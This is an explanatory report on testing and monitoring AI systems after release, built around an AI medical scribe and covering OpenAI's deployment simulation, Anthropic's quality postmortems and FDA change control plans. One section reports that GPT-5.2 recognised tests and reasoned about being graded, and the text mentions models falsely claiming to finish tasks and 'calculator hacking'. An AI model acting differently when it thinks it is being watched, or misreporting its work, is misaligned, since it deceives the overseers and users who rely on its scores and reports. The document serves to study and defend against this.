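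Newer products can still be sensitive to what a user happens to mention. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of a tool for health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The test used 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice tended to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the scenario said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. A worried person might easily pass on such a remark. No members of the public took part, so the test didn't measure what people would tell the tool or whether they would follow its advice.

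Trained users can do better. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of clinical questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time if they thought none of its cited sources supported the answer, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so part of this difference may be because some wrong answers were more convincing than others. Still, the result is a reason to test source citations with users before assuming that they help people catch errors.

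An AI scribe depends on its user in the same way, since the doctor is supposed to correct the draft. Linking each sentence of the note to a passage in the transcript might make errors easier to find, or it might reassure doctors so much that they stop checking. Scoring the drafts alone can't show which happens, so the hospital would need to give doctors drafts with known errors and count how many of the errors they correct, preferably at the end of a busy clinic.

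### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use. Adding more questions of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise those too.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured how recognisable its own tests are. The researchers showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it often recognised tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions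 or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also used a model to read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote out before answering. In tests of whether it would scheme or cheat, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be supervised or graded in 62% to 76% of cases in these tests, compared with 0.12% in real use.

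These figures don't show how much GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour. The monitoring models more often judged that such thoughts had affected its decisions in these tests than in more realistic ones, but a monitor can only read what the model writes down. The risk of misleading results is greatest for tests of honesty or obedience, where a model that recognises the test can often work out which answer the testers want. It is probably smaller for an AI scribe, because a good note looks much the same whether the consultation is acted or real. A hospital can reduce the risk cheaply by using real recordings, with patients' consent, instead of scripts that sound like training exercises.

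### Why a crash test works

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains why regulators can reasonably rely on crash tests even though cars also crash in conditions that nobody tested. It argues that relying on tests in this way is not reasonable for modern AI.

A crash test supports conclusions about other crashes because the same physics applies to them. If a car protects its passengers when it hits a barrier at 50 km/h, it should also protect them at 40 or 30, where the forces are smaller. Drug trials also rely on theory. Researchers have biological reasons to think that body weight affects how a drug acts, so they include patients of different weights and use the results to set doses for future patients of similar weight.

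Stanovsky and colleagues argue that nobody has a theory of deep learning, the use of large neural networks, that would let testers work out which cases are representative or what a pass on one case implies about another. Training can give a network any pattern that helps it produce the right outputs, and people can't yet identify which patterns it uses.

They illustrate this with a toy containing a chatbot. A regulator checks that the toy refuses dangerous requests, such as help with building a bomb, and accepts harmless ones, such as a recipe for chocolate cake. By chance, every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help" and no harmless one does. A toy that refuses any request containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still answer a child who types "provide instructions for building a bomb". The pneumonia model is a real case of the same problem, because it relied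 on the hospital the way this toy relies on the word "help".

Stanovsky and colleagues consider mathematical proof an impractical alternative to testing, because proving even simple properties of a large network for every possible input takes far too much computation. They recommend that a human approve the decisions of high-risk systems. For low-risk systems, they want developers to define the possible failures and tell users that nobody can fully prevent these failures.

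The comparison with cars is fair, though limited. A car should do better in a slower crash, but an image model can do worse on a milder distortion, as the glass blur experiments showed. The drug comparison partly undermines the argument. Doctors use some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials on suitable patients showed that the drugs work. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that regulators don't need a complete theory, but they say nobody can know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

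If testers draw cases at random from real use and can recognise failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, even for a system that nobody understands. The toy passed because the regulator made up the questions. A large enough random sample of what children really type would probably have included dangerous requests without the word "help". Without a theory of how the system works, though, testers can't draw conclusions about inputs unlike those they sampled. To use this method before release, they would need a sample of real use, which they may not be able to get.

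### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI can get one, because it already has conversations with its previous models. Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, each with the conversation leading up to it, and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
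4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, known or new, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for real use.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers applied this to four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task, and used AI models to do the grading. For the newest model, GPT-5.4, they settled their forecasts before looking at the results from real use. They made the forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect.

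Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's predictions had a correlation of about 0.88, while assuming the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2 gave about 0.87.

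A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know what will get worse. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where those tests had found no failures in any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but 13 cases are too few to say how large it is.

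Overall, the simulation's forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour rates were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. The simulation is therefore most useful when a rate has changed a lot, which a developer doesn't know in advance. It is still worth having, even if its average error is no smaller, because it sometimes reveals a new problem, which assuming no change can never do.

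The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change would have been closer, at 11.0.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed users' real conversations with GPT-5.4 through GPT-5.4 itself. The rates would have matched if the simulation had reproduced real conditions, but for the worst forecasts they did not. Most of the error therefore came from differences between the simulated and real software, including the tools available to the model, and not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the simulation, and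 the researchers say they have since fixed the difference they think mattered most.

Replaying conversations also makes tests harder to recognise. In replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 showed each of the three signs of evaluation awareness at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

### How far replaying can reach

Deployment simulation provides good evidence that tests before release can indicate later behaviour. It doesn't require a theory of how the model works, and anyone with the data can check its forecasts. But it works only where a developer has a sample of real use, and it leaves out much of what happens between a model and its users.

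The makers of a new kind of product, such as the first talking toy, have no earlier conversations to replay and would have to borrow some from elsewhere. Williams and colleagues tested borrowed conversations using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own data to 2.44 with WildChat, and the WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time. This is useful to outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's data, but both sets of conversations were with ChatGPT, so the test doesn't show how well conversations borrowed from a different product would work. Even an established product can attract new uses when it gains new abilities, and old conversations won't include those uses.

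The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show what the user would have said next. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer simulations. But in the Oxford study and *ChatBench*, many of the errors arose from what people told the model and what they did with its answers. Some harms also develop over a long conversation. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 32.1. Stopping after one reply may have caused this error, but the published results don't show whether it did.

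The researchers left out every conversation with an attached file, for technical reasons, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method would work on uploaded photographs, scans or recordings. Evidence from medical imaging gives some reason for caution, since changing the scanner can alter a model's outputs even when the medical question is the same.

Systems that take actions are even harder to test. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on such systems, points out that their behaviour depends on outside services, changing data and people's responses, which testers can't easily hold fixed. Some actions also shouldn't be carried out in a simulation. If a scribe can order blood tests, an unreleased version shouldn't place real orders. OpenAI partly solves this by having another model imitate the tools' responses. It tried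 this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code and other aids, a GPT-5.4 judge picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%. The judge was also a model, so it may have missed differences that would matter in practice.

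Like any test, the forecasts miss failures too rare to appear in the sample. They also depend on accurate grading. If graders miss half of all invented facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate.

An AI scribe that only writes notes is in some ways easier to test in simulation than a chatbot. It writes the note after the consultation ends, so a vendor can run a recording through a new version without guessing what anyone would have said next. The vendor still needs the original audio, permission to keep it, and people to check the notes. A hospital buying its first scribe has no recordings of its own, and recordings from the vendor's other customers may differ from its consultations as much as X-rays differ between hospitals.

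That hospital could run a silent trial instead. For a few weeks, the scribe would draft notes of real consultations while doctors kept writing their own, and reviewers would compare a random sample of the drafts with the recordings. This would test the scribe on the hospital's own patients, rooms and microphones. But because nobody would rely on the drafts, the trial couldn't show how many errors doctors would correct, or whether they would speak differently once the scribe was writing their notes. The hospital can learn that only by letting some of its doctors use the scribe and checking the notes they sign.

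## How behaviour changes after release

Suppose the hospital does this, finds the signed notes good enough and buys the scribe. Its results reflect the product, doctors and patients as they were during those weeks. All three can change while the product keeps its name, often without anyone telling the hospital.

### What can change

| What changes | Who can see it | Do earlier tests still apply? |
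|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer, and others if it tells them | No |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Whoever writes it, usually the scribe's vendor | Not reliably, since one line can lower quality |
| Reasoning settings, such as how long the model works before it answers | The vendor, though users may notice a change in speed | Only for the settings in the test |
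| Memory of earlier sessions | The vendor, and doctors if the product displays it | Not if the tests began with an empty memory |
| Retrieved documents, such as drug lists | Whoever maintains them, often the hospital | Not for outputs that depend on the new documents |
| Tools, such as a link to the ordering system | The tool's owner and usually the vendor | Not for tasks that use the tool |
| Serving hardware and its software | The company that runs the model | They should, unless the change introduces a fault |
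| Mix of users and patients | The hospital | Yes for each group, but not for the average |
| Users' habits | The hospital, if it looks | Perhaps for drafts, but not for signed notes |

A vendor may rent its model from another company, which may run it on a third company's servers, so quite possibly nobody can see all nine. The hospital knows its patients but usually doesn't know the prompt. The vendor does, but it may not hear about new server software.

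Some changes leave the earlier test results usable. Suppose tests found that the scribe made serious errors in 2% of ordinary consultations and 10% of those with an interpreter. If consultations with an interpreter rise from 5% to 30% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 2.4% to 4.4%, although the scribe works as before. A hospital that kept separate results for the two groups can calculate the new rate without another test.

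New weights require the most retesting, partly because prompts written for the old weights can stop working well. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) describes a chatbot that collects patients' answers to medical questionnaires. Prompts that worked with GPT-4o needed more tuning or did not work as expected with GPT-5. The paper advises developers to use a fixed, dated version of a model and to retest if they suspect an unannounced update. This helps, but a dated version keeps only the weights constant, and everything else in the table can still change.

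### Six changes at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers faults in the systems that run its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to its programming tool Claude Code and two related products. None of the six changes across the two accounts involved new model weights.

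| Change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Servers inserted stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | about 10 and 18 days |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
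| Claude Code discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days |
| A prompt line limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days |

The routing fault of August 2025 at first sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests there, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, some people got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. The fix of 4 September did not reach all of Anthropic's own services until 16 September, and it reached one of the cloud companies that resell its models even later.

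A configuration mistake caused the stray characters, such as a word of Thai in an English reply. The compiler fault was harder to find. A compiler translates program code into instructions for a particular chip, and this one could make the system drop the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, depending on unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on.

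Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open the investigation that found the faults until late that month. Its usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and early releases to small groups, had missed them. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that grades only the finished work can miss them. An AI scribe has less chance to recover, because if it writes the wrong dose, nothing later in the note is likely to correct it.

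Privacy controls also slowed the investigation, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A scribe vendor has even stronger reasons to restrict its staff's access to patient recordings. The hospital and the vendor can agree in advance which recordings engineers may examine after a complaint, and with whose consent.

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, the setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss of intelligence. It told users about the new setting and how to change it back, but most kept the default.

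The caching change was meant to save money by having Claude Code delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, Claude Code deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

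The third change came with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. After the release, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they withdrew the line.

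Both accounts come from the company responsible, which has an interest in how they are read. But they include unflattering facts, such as the weeks when users' reports were more accurate than the company's evaluations.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

In both episodes, Anthropic at first had difficulty distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, but about 10% of answers that come from the wrong servers. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall complaint rate rises only to 2.06%. When 16% do, it rises to 3.3%, which is much easier to notice.

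Overlapping faults are harder to diagnose. Engineers can trace a single fault by looking for the date complaints began and for something the affected users have in common. This doesn't work when three faults start on different days, affect different models and produce different symptoms. Fixing one fault also doesn't stop complaints about the others, so engineers may doubt a correct diagnosis. In 2025, the most visible clue was a jump in complaints on 29 August, which coincided with a change in server load that looked harmless. The load change had only increased the effect of a fault that was already three weeks old.

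### Behaviour that nobody tested for

Emergent behaviour arises from a combination of parts or conditions that nobody tested together. It occurs mostly because there are many more possible combinations than tests. For example, a product with ten settings, each with an old and a new value, has 1,024 possible combinations, but a team that tries each new value by itself tests only ten of them.

An ordinary bug is different because part of the software does something its developers did not intend. In the caching change, for example, the code should have deleted old reasoning once but deleted it at every turn. Engineers could identify the error, correct it and write a test to keep it from returning.

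The length limit was a reasonable instruction to be brief, and the model followed it, but combined with other changes to the prompt, it made the model's programming worse. Anthropic had noted that the new model's wordiness helped it on hard problems, so the limit may have cut text that the model was using to work things out. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was similar in that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

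A bug can also stay hidden until an unusual combination of conditions occurs, as the compiler fault did. The difficulty of finding a problem therefore doesn't tell engineers whether it is a bug or the combined effect of several parts that each work as intended. After fixing a bug, a team can test the corrected part. If several working parts combine to cause the problem, removing any one of them may cure it, but the next change may bring it back, so the team has to test the whole product again after each change.

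### When outputs shape later inputs

A system can also alter the data that later versions learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, describes a model feedback loop, in which people make decisions based on a model's predictions and those decisions then affect later training or validation data.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulation of a recommendation system whose model began without bias. Each positive decision made a positive outcome 20% more likely, and each negative decision made it 20% less likely. As the model was repeatedly retrained on these outcomes, its predictions moved away from people's real interests, until they were off by about 0.2 in opposite directions for the two groups. Because the model had learned to predict outcomes it was helping to cause, anyone who checked its predictions only against those outcomes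 would have thought it accurate.

A scribe vendor could create the same loop by training on signed notes. If a draft wrongly says that a patient has no allergies and the doctor signs it, the mistake enters the training data as a correct answer. The next version's drafts will match signed notes more closely, and doctors may change fewer of them, without the notes becoming more accurate.

Independent data can break the loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that a fairly small amount of real data stabilises language models that otherwise train on the output of earlier models. A simplified case shows how. Let a share r of each training set be notes that doctors wrote without a draft, and let the rest come from the previous version of the scribe. If each version reproduces its training data exactly, then after t rounds

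remaining gap = (1 − r)^t × original gap

where the gap is the difference between the scribe's notes and the doctors' own. With r at 10%, about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. With r at zero, the gap never closes. The independent notes have to include every kind of consultation that matters, however, and a hospital where everybody uses the scribe will soon have few new ones. It could keep a supply by asking some doctors to write a few notes a month from scratch.

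A system's outputs can affect its later inputs even if nobody retrains it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, these words abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. One analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with an estimate of what would have happened without the model. The research shows that people can pick up a model's habits of language within a few years, so recordings from before a product's release may gradually become less like the speech it receives. It does not show that any speech system became less accurate as a result.

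### Long conversations and stored memory

Behaviour can change within one conversation even when the model, the prompt and the servers stay the same. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) cites 2025 work by Laban and colleagues, in which performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when users gave the details over several messages instead of all at once. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to models answering too early and then relying too much on what they had already written.

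Instructions also tend to lose their effect during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research in which models departed significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds. This may be because the instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows.

A model's drift from its original goal during a long conversation does not necessarily grow without limit. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared models' replies over long exchanges with those of a reference that kept to the goal. The difference levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Testers may therefore not need extremely long conversations to see the worst of the effect. But the drift could still level off at a point unacceptable for medical advice, and a test of single replies would not show where.

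The direction of the change matters as well as its size. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, gives the example of a conversational tool that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. A reviewer who read only the opening replies might put the tool in too low a risk category.

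Stored memory could carry errors from one session to the next. Suppose an AI scribe reads a patient's previous note before drafting a new one. If it invented a penicillin allergy in March and the doctor missed it, the June draft may repeat the allergy, now with apparent support from the patient's record. Tests that start every recording with an empty memory can't detect this. Testers would have to run several consultations with the same patient in order and include a mistake in an early note to see whether later notes repeat it.

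### Testing each change

Developers usually check a change by rerunning a fixed set of tests, called a regression suite, to make sure that what worked before still works. A suite can find only the kinds of damage it tests for, as the length limit shows. A broader suite helps, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of reporting a drop that isn't real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so. The 3% drop was more convincing because it appeared in two models.

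The suite also has to run on the product that people use. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server can't reveal a routing fault. In 2026, many of its staff had been using a version of Claude Code for testing new features, and Anthropic said more of them would use the exact public version.

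In a gradual rollout, the developer gives a change to a small share of users, looks for problems, and then extends it in steps. Anthropic plans to do this for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, and to add "soak periods", during which the change stays in limited use before reaching more users. A gradual rollout reduces the number of people a fault can harm. It also makes complaints easier to trace to their cause, because the developer can compare users with and without the change on the same day.

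In 2025, Anthropic released changes to small groups first, but this did not catch the faults. A small trial group, like a small test set, will usually miss a rare fault. A two-week rollout is also too short to show what happens when doctors have used a scribe for six months and no longer read the drafts closely. A change that was harmless during rollout can also become harmful when something else changes later, as the routing fault became much worse with the new server load.

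A scribe vendor can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings, so that reviewers need to look only at the notes that differ in substance. This saves reviewers time, but it misses any error that both versions make.

### Changes a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators have particular difficulty with products that keep changing. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. A manufacturer generally has to make a new submission to change a device.

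A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes before making them. The FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them a basis in law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is not binding. It recommends that each plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

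The method has to state the pass marks in advance. The manufacturer must not introduce a change that fails unless it can resolve the failure. The FDA also wants each new version tested against both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. Without it, if a plan allowed each update to be up to one point less accurate than the last, a device could pass ten updates and end up ten points less accurate. The tests should cover the planned changes both individually and together, which should catch some emergent behaviour.

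*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use for Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the disease whom it classifies correctly). The manufacturer kept the test patients separate from the training patients and compared subgroup results with those of the earlier version. This works well for a device whose diagnoses doctors can check. A plan for an AI scribe would first have to specify what counts as a good enough note and who decides.

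Most AI medical devices still lack such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices (16.7%) that the FDA authorised in 2024.

A plan can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and says that most changes to a device's intended use would be difficult to assess in advance. It will consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these can go. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan is not general permission for a device to learn by itself or for its maker to swap in any new model. European law has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in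 its first assessment but, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

Changes that the manufacturer does not make are the hardest to plan for. If a company rents its model, the model's developer may alter it. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes a design, but the performance of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or audio) may drift without a design change.

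The FDA raised these problems in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the discussion paper that Arnold & Porter summarised. The agency asks how manufacturers should detect and respond to changes in other companies' models, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested the same trade before for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The paper changes no policy, and Covington, a law firm, thinks formal policy could take months or years. Comments closed on 19 October, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that more than 500 people and organisations had submitted them.

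Neither document settles how far a developer may rely on a judge model to choose updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standard for validating such judges. It proposes that when a judge has selected a change, the manufacturer should document a separate clinical evaluation. This seems right, because an update chosen for its high score from a judge will score well when the same judge grades it again.

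Many AI scribes may never come under these rules. The Congressional Research Service explains that American law excludes some software for administration and patient records from the definition of a medical device, and a tool that only drafts notes may fall under that exclusion. The hospital can still put the main parts of a change control plan into its contract with the vendor. The contract could require notice before the vendor changes the model or the prompt, require a rerun of agreed tests on agreed recordings, and give the hospital the right to go back to the previous version if the new one fails.

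## What monitoring has to record

A right to go back to the previous version helps only if the hospital notices that the new one is worse, which depends on what the hospital and the vendor record while the scribe is in use. Each reason that testing falls short requires a different kind of record.

| Why testing falls short | What to collect in use | For the AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are too varied to cover | A random sample of real inputs | Recordings drawn at random each month, plus extra ones from unusual consultations |
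| Serious failures are too rare to show up | A count of all uses, and incident reports | The number of notes, and an easy way for doctors, pharmacists and patients to report a bad one |
| Outputs have no single right answer | Expert review and users' corrections | Doctors' grades for sampled notes, and the changes doctors make to drafts |
| Tests differ from real use | What people do with the outputs, and what happens next | Signed notes, later corrections, harm that someone traces to a note |
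| The system changes after release | The version of everything that affects the output | Model, prompt, settings, microphone |

An incident is an event in which a system in use caused harm or came close to it. Suppose the hospital's doctors use the scribe for 20,000 notes a month, and reviewers check a random 200 against the recordings, which takes about 33 hours at ten minutes a note. If 3% of notes contain a serious error, the reviewers should find about six a month. But if the scribe invents an allergy in one note in 5,000, it produces about four such notes a month, and the sample will include one only about every two years. Doctors, pharmacists and patients together see far more notes than the reviewers do, so the hospital depends mostly on their reports to learn about failures this rare.

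Error reports are hard to interpret without a count of uses. Twelve reports in a month would be more worrying for 20,000 notes than for 60,000. Even with that count, reports don't give the error rate, because people don't notice every error or report every one they notice. If they notice one error in ten and report one in five of those, twelve reports represent 600 errors. Asking staff to report more could double the number of reports without any change in the scribe.

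Reviewers should also record why they looked at each note. Notes checked because of a complaint will contain more errors than usual, so reviewers should leave them out of any estimate of the overall error rate. Extra recordings of unusual consultations also skew the estimate, but this is easy to correct. If 1% of consultations involve an interpreter, a random sample of 200 will include about two, so the hospital might review another 50. If the error rate is 10% with an interpreter and 3% without, pooling all 250 notes would give about 4.5%, while weighting each group by its share of real consultations gives the correct rate of about 3.1%.

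### NIST's six categories

Rao and colleagues' review for NIST sorts monitoring into six categories. In April and May 2025, NIST held one workshop for 33 federal experts, another for 26 experts from outside government, and a third for 157 participants, including developers, companies that use AI, and academics. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers and grouped the material from the workshops and papers by theme.

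| Category | What it measures | Example for the AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled notes with a serious error |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Lost recordings, slow drafts |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How carefully doctors check drafts |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to get at stored recordings |
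| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Recordings kept past their deletion date |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Worse notes for patients with certain accents, across many hospitals |

The categories overlap. For example, if the scribe's servers cut off long recordings, the fault is operational, but the hospital may first notice that notes are missing information.

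Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the material from the papers, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. For an AI scribe, human factors are probably the most important category after functionality, because its designers assume that a doctor will correct the draft.

Practitioners in the study had no trusted standards for what to measure or which tools to use, and some had no plan for responding when monitoring found something unusual. Logs were often scattered across different parts of a system. Many participants also wanted performance baselines, without which an organisation can't tell whether this month's results are worse than usual. A hospital can get a baseline with little extra work by keeping the graded notes from its trial and having reviewers grade later notes the same way.

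Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are easy to find. Software can record the scribe's speed and uptime automatically, but neither is evidence that the notes are right. They also worried about Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. If the hospital paid the vendor a bonus for every draft that doctors left unchanged, the vendor could earn it by making the drafts more accurate or harder to edit.

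### One record for each consultation

Rao and colleagues set out to document problems, so they don't specify what a hospital should save. For the scribe, a good log would have one record per consultation, with enough detail to trace how an error got into a patient's file.

| Part of the record | Contents | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Date, clinic, language, telephone or face to face, number of speakers | Hospital |
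| Audio quality | Microphone, length, noise level, gaps, how much sound the speech detector discarded | Vendor |
| Versions | App, speech recogniser, language model, prompt, settings, any documents the scribe retrieved | Vendor and its suppliers |
| Draft | The transcript, and the exact text that the doctor first saw | Vendor |
| Doctor's edits | The signed note, and the time between opening the draft and signing it | Hospital, and the vendor if doctors edit in its app |
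| Later corrections | Amendments, complaints and incidents, with dates | Hospital |
| Review | Why reviewers chose the note, and their grades | Whoever arranged the review |

Suppose a note lists 50 mg of a blood pressure drug when the doctor meant 25, and a pharmacist notices six weeks later. An investigator with the full record can compare the recording, transcript, draft and signed note. If the doctor said "fifty, sorry, twenty-five" and the transcript contains both numbers, the language model used the wrong one. If the transcript contains only "fifty", the speech recogniser dropped the correction, perhaps because of poor audio. If the draft says 25, the doctor introduced the error while editing. Each error needs a different remedy, and the signed note alone doesn't show which one occurred.

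The record also helps the investigator find other patients who might be affected. If the fault began with a new version of the speech recogniser, the hospital can search for notes made with that version whose transcripts mention two doses of one drug.

Few published approaches follow a problem through a whole system like this. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, 37 academic and 57 from elsewhere, such as companies' own publications. It divides a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, any planning and tool use around it, the servers, and the application that people use. Most monitoring concentrates on the model, and none of the 94 sources covers all five layers.

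If the scribe retrieves a patient's earlier notes, the record has to include what it retrieved. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a draft is bad because a document was missing or because the model misused the right one. If the scribe can also order blood tests, the log has to include every step it took. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, which would not appear in a record of the final answer alone.

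### Why fewer edits can be a bad sign

Doctors' edits cost nothing to collect, cover every note, and come from someone who was in the room. But doctors also edit for style, and they miss errors. The following invented figures show how misleading a simple count of edited drafts can be.

| Per 1,000 drafts | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, drafts that the doctor corrects | 60 | 20 |
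| Other drafts that the doctor changes for style | 300 | 100 |
| All drafts that the doctor changes | 360 | 120 |
| Signed notes with a serious error | 40 | 80 |

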